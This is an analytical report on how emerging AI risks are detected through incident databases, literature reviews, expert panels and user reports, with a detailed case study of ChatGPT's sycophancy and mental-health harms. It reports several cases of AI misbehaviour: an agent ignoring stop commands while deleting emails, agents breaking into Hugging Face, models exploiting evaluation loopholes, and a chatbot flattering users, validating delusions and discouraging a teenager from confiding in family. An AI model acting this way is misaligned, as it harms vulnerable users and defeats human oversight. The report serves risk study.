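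MIT's *Incident timeline*, which uses data from the AI Incident Database, found that the share of incidents involving fraud, scams and targeted manipulation rose every year from 2021 to 2025. Systems that generate images, voices or video now account for about half of all incidents. Time magazine, using the same data, found that reports of malicious use had grown eightfold since 2022. Before 2023, self-driving cars, facial recognition and content moderation were among the systems that appeared most often. Since then, incidents involving deepfake video have outnumbered those involving all three combined.

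Much of the overall rise may reflect the growth of AI news. *AI incidents analysis and trends* (2026), an OECD conference presentation, reported that incidents were increasing in number but stable as a share of all AI-related events. The OECD has since noted on the monitor's website that the share has fallen. This share doesn't measure how often AI use causes harm, because AI news also covers things like product launches and company results, which can grow faster or slower than people's use of AI.

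### Why counts are not rates

A harm appears in a database only if somebody notices it, attributes it to AI and gets it published. The number of reports is therefore the number of harmful events multiplied by the chance of each step. The table uses invented numbers to illustrate this for an AI tool that causes the same number of harmful events two years in a row.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
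| Harmful events | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Somebody notices | 1,000 (50%) | 1,000 (50%) |
| They attribute the harm to AI | 200 (20%) | 300 (30%) |
| They get it published | 20 (10%) | 60 (20%) |

Reports of harm from an AI tool could triple from one year to the next because victims have become better at recognising AI's part in the harm and journalists have become more interested, even if the amount of harm stays constant. If people also used the tool twice as much in the second year, the harm per use would have halved. Reports could also stay flat while harm rises, for example if harmful events doubled but journalists became half as likely to cover them.

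Researchers can rarely check a database against a complete record, but California provides one for self-driving cars. Companies testing them on its public roads must report every collision within ten days and the cars' mileage once a year. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared these reports with the AI Incident Database's entries on autonomous vehicles from January 2019 to February 2025.

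The database gained between zero and four such incidents a month, while the state recorded up to 22 collisions a month. The correlation between the two monthly series was 0.123, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is none. Shifting one series by up to six months, to allow for late reporting, raised the correlation to at most 0.199, which was not statistically significant. The comparison puts the database at a slight disadvantage, because its series also included some incidents outside California and some involving Teslas under human supervision. Even so, a company that relied on the database's monthly counts would have learned almost nothing about when collisions were rising.

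The mileage records also made it possible to calculate incidents per million miles. This rate declined from December 2020 to November 2024, while the number of incidents in the database was nearly flat. The decline could be due to chance (p = 0.274).

For most AI systems there are no such figures, so researchers have to estimate them. Mengesha and colleagues did this for conversations in which US users sought support from a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They estimated that there were about 4 million such conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025, and that the chatbot encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, in about 2.4 million of them in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. The number of conversations with a harmful response therefore grew to about 1.7 times its 2024 level, while their share fell from 60% to 33%.

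These estimates rely on OpenAI's own figures for ChatGPT, which the researchers extended to other companies' chatbots. They estimated a 59% probability that the rate of harm was falling while use grew, and a 10% probability that both were growing. They could not classify the trend in the remaining cases. The databases alone could not have shown this, since they contained only a handful of cases, compared with an estimate in the millions.

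### What the databases miss

Near misses seldom make the news because they cause no harm. Both collections accept them in principle, and the OECD's hazard category covers many of them, but someone must first publish the story. In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) point out that other high-risk industries collect near misses systematically, while AI has no widely adopted system for doing so. MIT's *Incident overview* classifies only 2% of the incidents in the AI Incident Database as happening before a system's release, when a developer would hope to catch a fault.

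Harms that develop slowly are also hard to report. Mengesha and colleagues describe a credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes of a non-English-speaking country. No applicant can afford to pursue the case, no journalist covers it, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone identifying the pattern. The MIT tracker rates individual incidents, so it cannot capture harms that build up over many events, such as job losses.

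For organisations scanning for new risks, the most important gap in these databases is unprecedented harms. A harm is recorded as an AI incident only if someone suspects that AI was involved. For example, a fluent but false sentence that the transcription model Whisper added to a medical record could go unnoticed for years. Even a reported harm may not fit the database's categories. Sidhu and colleagues observe that most incidents would now fall under "other" in a list of technologies written before the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method will not identify new mechanisms of harm.

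Incident databases record risks that someone has already met, so they are unlikely to be the first place a risk appears. But a risk that one company has met may be new to another, and a database can help the second company hear of it sooner.

### Clusters and scenarios

A risk scenario needs a believable account of how harm happens, and one well-described case can provide that without any statistics. If the developer of the pricing agents in the earlier example searched the AI Incident Database, it would find Incident 1559, an allegation that Kalibrate's fuel-pricing software enabled Californian petrol stations to coordinate higher prices. This is only an allegation, and it concerns existing software rather than AI agents, but it would give the developer a reason to consult a competition economist before dropping the risk from its list.

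The same is true of loss of control, one of the four risks the EU Code always includes. In Incident 1542, an AI agent called OpenClaw reportedly tried to delete the emails of Meta's AI alignment director in February 2026 and carried on despite commands to stop. This was far from a catastrophe, but a developer could use it to ask what would happen if an agent with access to more important systems ignored commands to stop.

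Several similar entries may suggest that a problem is spreading. In early May, the AI Incident Database (2026) reported a "pronounced cluster" of incidents involving agents among its entries from February to April. About two months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The cluster did not predict that attack, but it was a public sign that agents deserved closer attention.

Clusters can also come from the way editors work. The entries for May to July include many cases from Kosovo. According to *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026), reports of manipulated media around an election there led Atherton, who edits the roundups, to read the local press and work backwards in time. This added harms to the database that the international media had barely covered, but the number of entries reflects how thoroughly one editor searched and doesn't measure how dangerous Kosovo is. A cluster is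 therefore a reason to investigate further, using other evidence.

Reporting delays make this harder. The petrol price allegation is dated June 2022 but entered the database only in 2026. Abraham and colleagues found that reports about self-driving cars arrived an average of 170 days after the event, whereas half of the deepfake reports since 2021 arrived within about a day. A developer might therefore learn early about a new kind of scam but wait months to read about a new kind of mechanical failure.

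### Whether anybody acts on the entries

The databases reach journalists and report writers. In early 2026 a post on the AI Incident Database's blog described deepfake fraud as "a default business model". Four days later the Guardian reported deepfake fraud on an industrial scale and attributed the finding to a study. Abraham and colleagues, one of whom works for the Responsible AI Collaborative, saw this as a sign of public demand for such judgements and of the responsibility to get them right. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) says that Time and the 2026 World Disasters Report have used its results.

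Press coverage doesn't show that an entry has led a developer or regulator to assess a new risk, but specialists do seem interested. Of 44 AI risk and safety professionals surveyed by Mengesha and colleagues, 42 said they would use incident trends on a dashboard if they could trust them. People interviewed for the same project mostly relied on news alerts, personal contacts and occasional searches.

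Wei and Heim (2025) argue in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* that the independent databases lack support from industry and government, and often lack the information needed to learn from an incident. For example, the cause of the Toyooka incident is unknown, so a developer can learn from its entry that a bus swerved into a wall, but not which part of the system to check.

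### How to collect better reports

Wei and Heim studied reporting systems in nine US industries, including aviation, nuclear power, medicines and pesticides. Their framework covers a system's purpose, who reports to whom, which types of event count, whether near misses qualify, whether reporting is compulsory, who learns the reporter's identity, and what happens after a report is made.

The purpose of an incident reporting system affects most other choices about its design. Some systems exist to help an industry learn from its mistakes, and others to hold companies responsible for them. One system can rarely do both, because a company will not volunteer its near misses to an agency that may fine it. Wei and Heim suggest that policymakers may need to build separate systems. Systems built for learning are probably more useful for emerging risks, since finding these risks often depends on companies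 reporting something odd before anybody knows whether it matters.

They also recommend collecting reports from many kinds of people. The US aviation regulator runs at least eight voluntary programmes for different workers, from pilots to airport staff. One study estimated that the regulator's systems captured 91% of aircraft collisions with wildlife. Air traffic staff submitted only 7% of the reports, but they added information to another 7% that also came from other sources.

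Pesticides are perhaps a closer comparison, because they can harm people far from the original user. Farm workers, doctors, poison control centres and state governments all supply information about them. Evidence of a transcription error may be similarly divided among the patient, the doctor and the software company, with none of them having enough to recognise the fault.

More reports would help only if people counted incidents in the same way. Sidhu and colleagues propose common monitoring guidelines and a reporting template, but note that organisations disagree on what an incident is. The EU's legal definition of a serious incident requires actual harm, whereas the AI Incident Database also accepts near harm. It is also unclear whether a recurring failure is one incident or many. Someone could reasonably record each sentence that Whisper invented as a separate incident, or all of them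 as one.

Mengesha and colleagues deal with this by having analysts write a precise question before they count anything. It specifies who or what is at risk, what exposes them to the harm, the event to count and the period. For Whisper, the question could be how many of the patient visits that doctors record with an AI transcription tool each year produce notes with an invented sentence. Analysts then use direct measurements where they exist, combine partial sources where they do not, and otherwise ask experts for a plausible range. If the highest plausible figure is more than 100 times the lowest, they give no estimate.

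Declining to estimate is useful because it shows which data are missing. For the medical note-taking tool built on Whisper, the number of visits is public, but only the company or its customers could count the invented sentences. New legal duties to report serious incidents will not fill many of these gaps, because neither the EU nor California requires authorities to publish the reports they receive.

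## Reviews of the research literature and the expert panels behind them

Incident reports come only after something has gone wrong. Research can give an earlier warning, because an experiment can show what a model is able to do before it harms anybody. But a single paper is easy to overlook or overrate, and few developers or regulators have time to follow a whole field. Many rely on reviews that bring studies together, often with a panel of experts to interpret them.

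The MIT AI Risk Repository lists the risks that researchers have described, while the International AI Safety Report weighs the evidence for a smaller number. A risk appears in either one only if the papers or experts chosen for it cover that risk.

### How 43 documents became a list of 777 risks

A team led from MIT built the Repository in 2024. They began by searching Scopus, a database of academic papers, and seven preprint servers, which host papers before peer review (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, *The AI Risk Repository*, 2024). They looked for English-language works that combined a term for AI, a word such as "framework" or "taxonomy", and "risk", "harm" or "hazard".

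The searches and expert suggestions produced 17,288 records. Two team members read titles and abstracts while software ranked the remaining records by likely relevance, and they stopped after 7,945. The team then assessed 91 documents in full and kept 43. Fewer than half of these, 21, came from the search. Another 13 came from following citations and nine from experts, mainly people who had written documents already on the list.

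Five authors copied out each risk as its source document described it, which gave 777 entries. The team sorted them using an existing classification of risks from language models, changing the categories wherever entries did not fit. This produced seven broad domains, such as misinformation and misuse, and 23 subdomains. One person coded each entry and discussed doubtful cases with the others.

A company that already has its own list of risks can check it against the result. On average, the 43 documents covered about a third of the 23 subdomains, and the most thorough covered 16, so a developer that had adopted any one of them would have missed at least seven.

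The Repository is much less useful for early warning, because its team kept only broad classifications of risk and excluded work on a single sector, a single type of risk or a very specific tool. *Careless Whisper*, for example, would not have qualified. A new harm enters the Repository only after somebody includes it in a general classification and the team finds that classification.

### From a long list to a short list of priorities

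The Repository has grown in three updates since then. The fourth version, from December 2025, added nine documents and brought the total to more than 1,700 risks, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025). The Initiative's site index still lists that version as the latest.

The Repository's 1,700 entries include repeats, so if ten documents each describe discrimination, it has at least ten entries for discrimination. The number of entries has more than doubled since 2024, but the number of subdomains has risen only from 23 to 24. Researchers may have already thought of nearly every kind of risk by 2024, or the categories may be so broad that almost anything fits. For example, Whisper's invented sentences could go under "false or misleading information" or "lack of capability or robustness", and a hospital would not learn of the problem from either label.

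The MIT team used the Delphi method to decide which risks matter most. In this method, experts answer anonymously over several rounds, and after each round they see the others' ratings and reasons and can change their own ratings. Anonymity makes it harder for a well-known expert to sway the rest, and sharing reasons clears up disagreements that arise only because experts read a definition differently.

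In late 2025, 272 experts rated the 24 subdomains over three rounds for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). For each risk, they estimated the probability of each level on a five-point scale of harm over the next five years, once assuming that organisations would carry on as now and again assuming that they would take practical, cost-effective precautions. Under the first assumption, the five risks with the highest expected severity were dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, and false information.

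Competitive dynamics, in which developers or states race one another and release unsafe systems as a result, accounted for only 1% of the entries in the 2024 Repository. But the panel gave it the same severity rating as dangerous capabilities, 3.49 out of 5. Setting priorities by how often the literature mentions each risk would have put it near the bottom.

The probabilities need more caution than the ranking. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by late 2030 if practices did not change. "Catastrophic" could mean either more than a million deaths or losses above $100 billion, which is a much lower bar. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds may not be equivalent, and that the figures are summaries of beliefs, not calibrated frequencies. For dangerous capabilities, the average estimate was 21.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of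 16.9% to 26.4%. That interval presumably describes how much the average might change with a different group of similar experts, and it doesn't show how likely the experts are to be right.

The experts had to rate the possible mistreatment of AI systems, but none of the scale's ten areas of harm covered harm to an AI. The researchers told them to adapt the column on human rights. Several experts said that their ratings reflected confusion about the question, and the team left the risk out of its main chart. The same thing could happen to any harm that the designers of a scale did not have in mind.

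The study was also not designed to find new risks, since the experts rated categories that were already in the Repository.

The panel's 272 experts came from 37 countries, according to PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030*. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* describes them as risk managers from banks and other large companies, staff of government AI safety institutes, academics and policymakers. The panel concluded that AI users and affected members of the public were the most vulnerable to the risks, but the description mentions nobody chosen for belonging to either group. Ziosi and colleagues found the same weakness across AI risk management, where many frameworks call for involving affected people but the methods for doing so remain limited or little used.

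### How the International AI Safety Report uses more than 100 experts

World leaders at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England mandated the International AI Safety Report. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published the second edition in February. It covers "emerging risks", meaning risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. This is narrower than the usual sense, because a new harm from an older or simpler system would not count. The first edition also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, but the second leaves these to other assessments, including one by a United Nations scientific panel.

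More than 100 experts took part. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chaired the project and led a writing team of over 30 people. More than 30 countries and international organisations, including China, Kenya, the EU and the OECD, nominated members of an advisory panel. Outside specialists commented on early chapter drafts. The advisory panel, senior researchers, and representatives of civil society and companies then reviewed a combined draft. The companies included OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whose models the writers were assessing.

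Reviewers could not veto anything. The writers decided which comments to accept, and Bengio had final responsibility. Government nominees bring knowledge of different countries and make it harder for a government to dismiss the findings, while the writers and specialist reviewers supply most of the expertise on particular risks. A single panel often has to provide all of this. The civil society reviewers were mostly think tanks and research institutes, rather than groups such as trade unions or patients' organisations that might speak for people harmed by AI.

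The writers also handled disagreement differently from the MIT team. Where experts differed, they described the positions rather than voting or averaging opinions. On jobs, for example, some economists expect new work to replace what AI automates, while others expect employment and wages to fall significantly. Readers get the reasons for each view but cannot tell how many of the 100 experts hold it. The Delphi study's averages, by contrast, can hide a split between people who expect disaster and people who expect very little harm.

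The chapter on manipulation shows how research can provide an early sign of a risk. In one experiment with 25,982 participants, AI-written text shifted opinions on policy issues by 9 percentage points, compared with 8 for human-written text. In another study, with 76,977 participants, models became about 1.8 points more persuasive for every tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them. Yet only about 1% of the content flagged as misleading on social media is classified as AI-generated. The experiments measured persuasiveness while there was still little sign of widespread harm, which is when a warning is most useful. They can't show how much harm will follow, because participants have to read the text, whereas a propagandist has to find an audience first.

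The evidence is thinner on how much harm AI is already doing. For scams, fraud, blackmail and non-consensual intimate images, Bengio and colleagues conclude that individual cases are well documented but that "systematic data on their prevalence and severity remains limited". They also find strong evidence that criminals and state-backed groups use AI in cyberattacks, but say nobody has established whether it has increased the overall scale and severity of attacks. The literature therefore provides no firm estimate of how likely or severe these harms are, which is partly why risk assessment depends so much on expert judgement.

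### Choosing 76 specialists

In a smaller survey, *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) asked specialists to judge 27 measures that developers could take, such as outside audits and whistleblower protection. The specialists rated each measure against four types of risk drawn from the EU's AI Act: disruption of critical sectors; damage to democratic processes; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; and harmful bias and discrimination. They then picked the ten measures they thought would work best together.

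The researchers selected people by reputation, looking for influential publications, leading roles in professional organisations and participation in major AI conferences. They did not check whether anyone's past predictions had come true. They found names through Google Scholar, papers they considered influential, recommendations from colleagues and their own professional networks. Three of the six authors worked at the Future of Life Institute, so those networks may have included a disproportionate number of people who were already worried about AI.

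They approached 303 people and received 76 complete responses. Another 29 people started the survey but did not finish it. The response rates in this table follow from the published percentages:

| Sector | Share of the 303 approached | Share of the 76 who completed it | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academia | 37.6% | 40.8% | 27% |
| Non-profits | 34.0% | 39.5% | 29% |
| Industry | 17.2% | 7.9% | 12% |
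| Other | 11.2% | 11.8% | 26% |

The 7.9% from industry was six people. Uuk and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed practical knowledge of whether the measures can be carried out. This matters for one of their main findings, that at least 91% of the experts considered every measure technically feasible. The respondents also had to assume that the law required every measure, companies carried it out properly and a capable regulator was checking, which removes many of the difficulties that a company's staff would probably raise.

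The team matched experts to risks when recruiting but not when analysing the answers. It sought people from five fields and ended up with 29 in AI safety, 14 in discrimination and bias, 13 in democratic processes, 12 in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and eight in critical infrastructure. All 76 rated measures against all four types of risk, and the main charts combine their answers. As a result, about one in ten of the experts rating whether audits would protect critical sectors such as digital infrastructure specialised in infrastructure. People could answer "I don't know", but a bias specialist's hunch about nuclear risks counted as much as a nuclear specialist's answer.

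### Would a different panel have given a different answer?

The published results break down the top-ten choices by field, so it is possible to estimate how much the panel's mix of fields mattered. AI safety specialists made up 38% of the panel. The last column of this table shows the estimated results if they had made up only a fifth, assuming everybody gave the same answers and the balance among the other fields stayed the same.

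| Measure chosen in the top ten | AI safety specialists (29) | Everyone else (47) | Actual result | Result with AI safety at one-fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside audits before release | 76% | 57% | 64% | 61% |
| Releasing powerful models in stages | 59% | 30% | 41% | 36% |
| Risk assessment before training | 7% | 51% | 34% | 42% |

Outside audits remain the most popular choice either way, so their lead doesn't seem to depend much on the mix of fields. The other two measures swap second and third place. Only two of the 29 AI safety specialists chose risk assessment before training, compared with about half of everyone else.

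A more balanced panel wouldn't necessarily be more accurate. Some respondents doubted that anyone can forecast a model's abilities well enough before training to assess its risks, and AI safety specialists may be best placed to know that. But they may also pay less attention to problems that are visible before training, such as biased data. A single percentage for the whole panel hides the disagreement that would help a reader weigh representativeness against competence.

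The effect of having too few industry respondents can be estimated only roughly, because the results are broken down by field and not by sector. If none of the six industry respondents chose audits, and none would have done so had industry made up the intended 17% of the panel, audits would still have appeared in 58% of the top-ten lists. This estimate does not account for the academics and non-profit staff who did not reply, who may have been less concerned about AI than those who completed a long survey during the August holidays.

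Uuk and colleagues also note that they did not invite specialists in AI's effects on labour markets, education or the creative industries to take part in the survey.

Agreement between panels can be misleading too, because some people sit on several of them. Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT, was an author of the 2024 Repository paper, a writer for the International AI Safety Report, a respondent to the survey of 76 and a contributor to the Delphi study. Ben Bucknall and Malcolm Murray took part in the last three. This overlap isn't improper, since the field is small and people with relevant knowledge are in demand. But if a risk ranks highly in all these projects, a regulator has less independent evidence than the number of experts suggests. Several panels could also overlook a risk that is unfamiliar to the people they share.

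### What the lists leave out, and how late they are

Ziosi and colleagues repeat a warning from earlier research that lists of risks can give a misleading sense of completeness when there is little data behind them. The Repository's size makes this mistake more likely, because a company that has checked its product against 1,700 entries may think its assessment is complete, although the entries cover only the risks included in 74 documents.

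Some of those documents also depend on incident reports. Of the nine that the Repository added in December 2025, one classified 499 publicly reported incidents and another classified 135. A harm that was never publicly reported could therefore be missing from both the incident databases and part of the literature, so the two are not independent sources.

The same update shows how slowly material arrives. One of the nine documents was a British government paper from 2023, and four others dated from 2024. The Delphi study came out about half a year after its last answers.

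The International AI Safety Report was more current, but events still overtook it. It was released in February 2026 and covered evidence published before December 2025. Bengio and colleagues wrote that nobody had reported a general-purpose AI system carrying out a cyberattack from start to finish in the real world, and the Hugging Face break-in followed in July. They had also warned that models were increasingly finding loopholes in evaluations, so a relevant early sign was in the literature, but the literature had not kept up with what models could do with this behaviour.

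The volume of research also makes it hard to keep up. The preprint server arXiv receives tens of thousands of papers a month. Most have nothing to do with AI risk, but a person or a program has to check which ones do. The two people who screened records for the Repository in 2024 read 7,945 over the whole project, far fewer than arXiv receives in a month.

### Using AI to screen the literature

Software already does part of this work. For the Repository, the two screeners labelled a random sample of records as relevant or irrelevant, and the program ASReview learned from those labels which records to show them next. They planned to stop once they had read enough records, had found nothing relevant in the last 50, and had found four key papers they already knew about. These rules are meant to achieve a sensitivity of 95%, the share of relevant records that the screeners find. At that rate,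 a search that found 21 suitable documents would have missed about one.

The 95% was a target, and the team's small check went less well. When the other conditions were met, only three of the four key papers had turned up, and the program had ranked the fourth several thousand records further down the queue. The team attributed this to a bug. It switched to a different model, which found the missing paper within the first two records, and later rechecked some of the records it had rejected. The screeners never read the other 9,343 records. Four papers are far too few to give an error rate, but the episode shows that a program can rank an important document far too low. The team noticed only because it already knew which paper to look for.

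Reviewers cannot list the key papers on a risk that nobody has recognised. A program that learns from examples may also do worse on new risks, because it tends to favour papers like those people have already marked as relevant. The first paper on an unfamiliar harm may come from a clinic or a law school and use none of the usual vocabulary.

Language models could read far more papers than people can, but there is little published evidence on how often they miss unfamiliar risks. Researchers have mostly reported using them for other tasks. Uuk and colleagues, for example, used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to help summarise about 120 pages of comments from their experts. People reviewed the summaries, and the team warned that mistakes could remain but gave no error rate.

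An organisation could measure how well a system spots new risks in the literature by testing it on past papers. For example, it could give the system only papers from the first half of 2024 and see whether it flags *Careless Whisper* as a sign of danger to patients. It would also need to count false alarms, because a system that flagged every paper would catch every risk without reducing the amount people have to read.

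## User reports: ChatGPT's flattery and its users' mental health

Users can encounter a new harm long before researchers study it, but their reports are hard to interpret. In the spring of 2025, some users of OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, complained that an update had made it absurdly flattering, and the company withdrew the update within days. Others happily told OpenAI that ChatGPT had understood them as no person ever had and shed light on the mysteries of the universe. These messages were the more serious warning, and OpenAI took months to work out what they meant.

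### The update that testers liked

The update changed GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model at the time. OpenAI trains such models partly by reinforcement learning, in which reward signals score the model's answers and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy, a model's tendency to please users at the expense of honesty or good advice. The updated model not only flattered people but also fuelled their anger, validated their doubts and urged them to act on impulse.

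A thumbs-up shows how a user felt about an answer at that moment. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's conversations with ChatGPT change over time.

None of OpenAI's checks before release measured flattery. The safety tests could block a release, but they dealt mostly with malicious users rather than ordinary users whom the chatbot might flatter. Results looked good in tests of maths, coding and general behaviour, and in A/B tests, which give a new version to a small number of users and compare their ratings, preferences and usage with those of people on the old version.

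The New York Times article *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Four employees said that people in the A/B tests were more likely to return daily to the new version of ChatGPT. By then, the return rate had become an important measure for the team that ran ChatGPT.

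The only unfavourable result came from staff who had spent time talking to the model, some of whom told managers that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI maintains that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in this testing, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Employees, however, recalled that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had found the new version too eager to validate users and had set up an internal channel to discuss sycophancy. In both accounts, managers gave several favourable metrics more weight than the one unfavourable opinion.

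This is understandable, because the A/B results came from the people the product was for, while the testers' unease had no score and no agreed threshold. But the good A/B results were weaker evidence than they looked. Training had rewarded the model for answers that users rated highly, and the A/B test then measured, among other things, how highly users rated its answers. A good result was therefore likely, and it showed little about whether the answers were good for users.

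OpenAI and others in the industry already knew about the risk. OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged sycophancy, and its researchers were studying emotional reliance, but the company had not added any test from that work to its release process. Anthropic, a competitor, had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022.

### Four days in April

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. Users complained at once. When one mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT answered that it had potential. Late on Sunday the company changed the instructions that the model receives with every conversation, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

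The complaints worked because the flattery was ridiculous. A milder version had apparently passed without comment. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and these included the March version that the company had just restored. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that the company kept that version because an earlier one would have lost gains in maths, science and coding. Users' complaints therefore removed the obvious flattery but left a milder form in place for hundreds of millions of people.

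OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy, invite some users to try new versions before release, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. Most importantly, it said problems with a model's behaviour could now block a release based on testers' judgement, even if the A/B results were good. The company did not explain how many testers would have to object, or who would decide.

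Commercial pressure could still work against safety. In October 2025 Nick Turley, who ran ChatGPT, told all staff that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that a newer, safer model was not connecting with users. A memo linked to this message set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

### How the reports reached OpenAI

The delighted emails had started in March, before the April update. Altman forwarded some to colleagues and asked them to investigate. OpenAI had no easy way to find out whether the writers were a few dozen unusual people or part of a much larger group, because its investigators searched conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, not for signs of distress.

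A user who is having delusions is unlikely to report the conversation as faulty, and may well give it a thumbs-up. Most reports of harm came from other people or from users who had recovered, and journalists collected many of them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. The Decoder's *NYT reporter says ChatGPT is steering users who are losing touch* describes how ChatGPT repeatedly advised people who were distressed or absorbed in conspiracy theories to email Hill, whom it called "empathetic".

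Other reports came from families. In August 2025 a mother wrote in the New York Times that her 29-year-old daughter had asked ChatGPT to help write a suicide note. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) notes that the chatbot had not encouraged the woman to kill herself, but had not alerted anyone, which the law would have required a human therapist to do. The conversation would probably have passed a test that looked only for harmful advice.

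The same month, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died in April, sued the company. Their son first used ChatGPT for schoolwork and began discussing suicide with it in March. It sometimes suggested a crisis line but also discouraged him from telling his family. The April update cannot explain most of these cases, because it was live for only a few days and the crises the newspaper described continued through the spring and summer.

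Clinicians were publishing warnings too. Psychiatric Times' *Preliminary Report on Chatbot Iatrogenic Dangers* (2025; "iatrogenic" means caused by treatment) attributed incidents involving self-harm and psychosis to the lack of mental health professionals in chatbot development. In June, Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described the company's work on vulnerable users to colleagues, and some of them shared the experiences of their own relatives and friends.

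Landymore wrote on the news site Futurism that OpenAI had sent reporters the same statement for more than a month before it admitted in August that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency.

OpenAI could have begun looking into chatbots' effects on users' mental health much earlier. In 2020 its technology ran Replika, an app for creating AI companions, and many users fell in love with theirs. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, tested how the underlying model handled questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. Krueger later said that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen." OpenAI and Replika stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI banned developers from using its tools for adult content. The ban covered sexual material in other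 companies' products but didn't address people coming to depend on a chatbot.

In 2024 OpenAI studied users' dependence on ChatGPT. Outside testers of a new voice feature had said "I'll miss you" to the chatbot when the tests ended. With researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), the company analysed survey responses from more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people for a month. Using voice made no difference to people's mental and social outcomes, but the heaviest users had the worst outcomes on average. Heavy use may have harmed people, or people who were already struggling may have used ChatGPT more.

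### From scattered reports to a measured risk

In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which flattered users less and pushed back against delusional ideas. It was also working with over 90 physicians to write scoring guides for long conversations. On 3 October it updated GPT-5 again to handle users' distress better, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025).

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, published on 27 October 2025, sets out how the company turned these reports into a risk it could track. OpenAI first maps the types of harm, then measures them using tests, real conversations and user research. Outside experts review its definitions, called "taxonomies", which are detailed guides to what a sensitive conversation looks like and what a good or bad reply would be. The company then retrains the model or changes the product, and measures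 again.

The October work covered three areas: psychosis, mania and similar emergencies; self-harm and suicide; and emotional reliance on AI. In the first area, OpenAI started with psychosis and mania because they are relatively common emergencies with intense symptoms. It argued that its work on suicide already covered the most acute form of depression. Clinicians agreed with these choices, but OpenAI seems to have made them first. Eating disorders, which Krueger had tested in 2020, were not a separate area.

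Heidecke's team estimated the size of each problem from a statistical sample of conversations. Platformer, a technology newsletter, converted the shares into people, using the more than 800 million who were then using ChatGPT each week:

| Sign in the conversations | Share of weekly users | Approximate number of people | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
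| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

The message figure for suicide is broader than the user figure because it also counts implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan. Some people appear in more than one row, so the total number of people could be from 1.2 million to nearly 3 million.

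The figures also cover only one week. The yearly total would be 560,000 if the same people showed signs of psychosis or mania every week, and about 29 million if the group changed completely each week. The figures don't show how many of these people ChatGPT had harmed, since many would have been ill anyway, or how many others were at risk. Mental health professionals told the New York Times that the company might be understating the danger, because studies suggest that 5% to 15% of the population is prone to delusional thinking.

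### Why rare events are hard to count

Suppose 100,000 people use ChatGPT in a week and 70 of them, or 0.07%, show signs of psychosis or mania. A detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags only 0.1% of everyone else will flag 63 of the 70, plus about 100 others. The total of 163 is more than twice the true number. Halving the false alarm rate would lower the total to 113 without any change in the users.

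A company can correct for this by having people check samples of both flagged and unflagged conversations. OpenAI said it accepts some false alarms to catch more real cases, and warned that its estimates might "change materially". It did not publish the detector's error rates with the figures, so outsiders cannot tell whether 0.07% is more likely to be too high or too low.

Small tests can also miss rare harms. In an A/B test with 10,000 people on the new version and 10,000 on the old one, about seven people in each group would show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. If the new version doubled its group's number to 14, the increase would be hard to distinguish from chance, because two equally safe versions would produce a split at least as uneven as 14 to 7 about one time in five. The April test could easily have missed a doubling of the risk, even if somebody had been looking for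 one.

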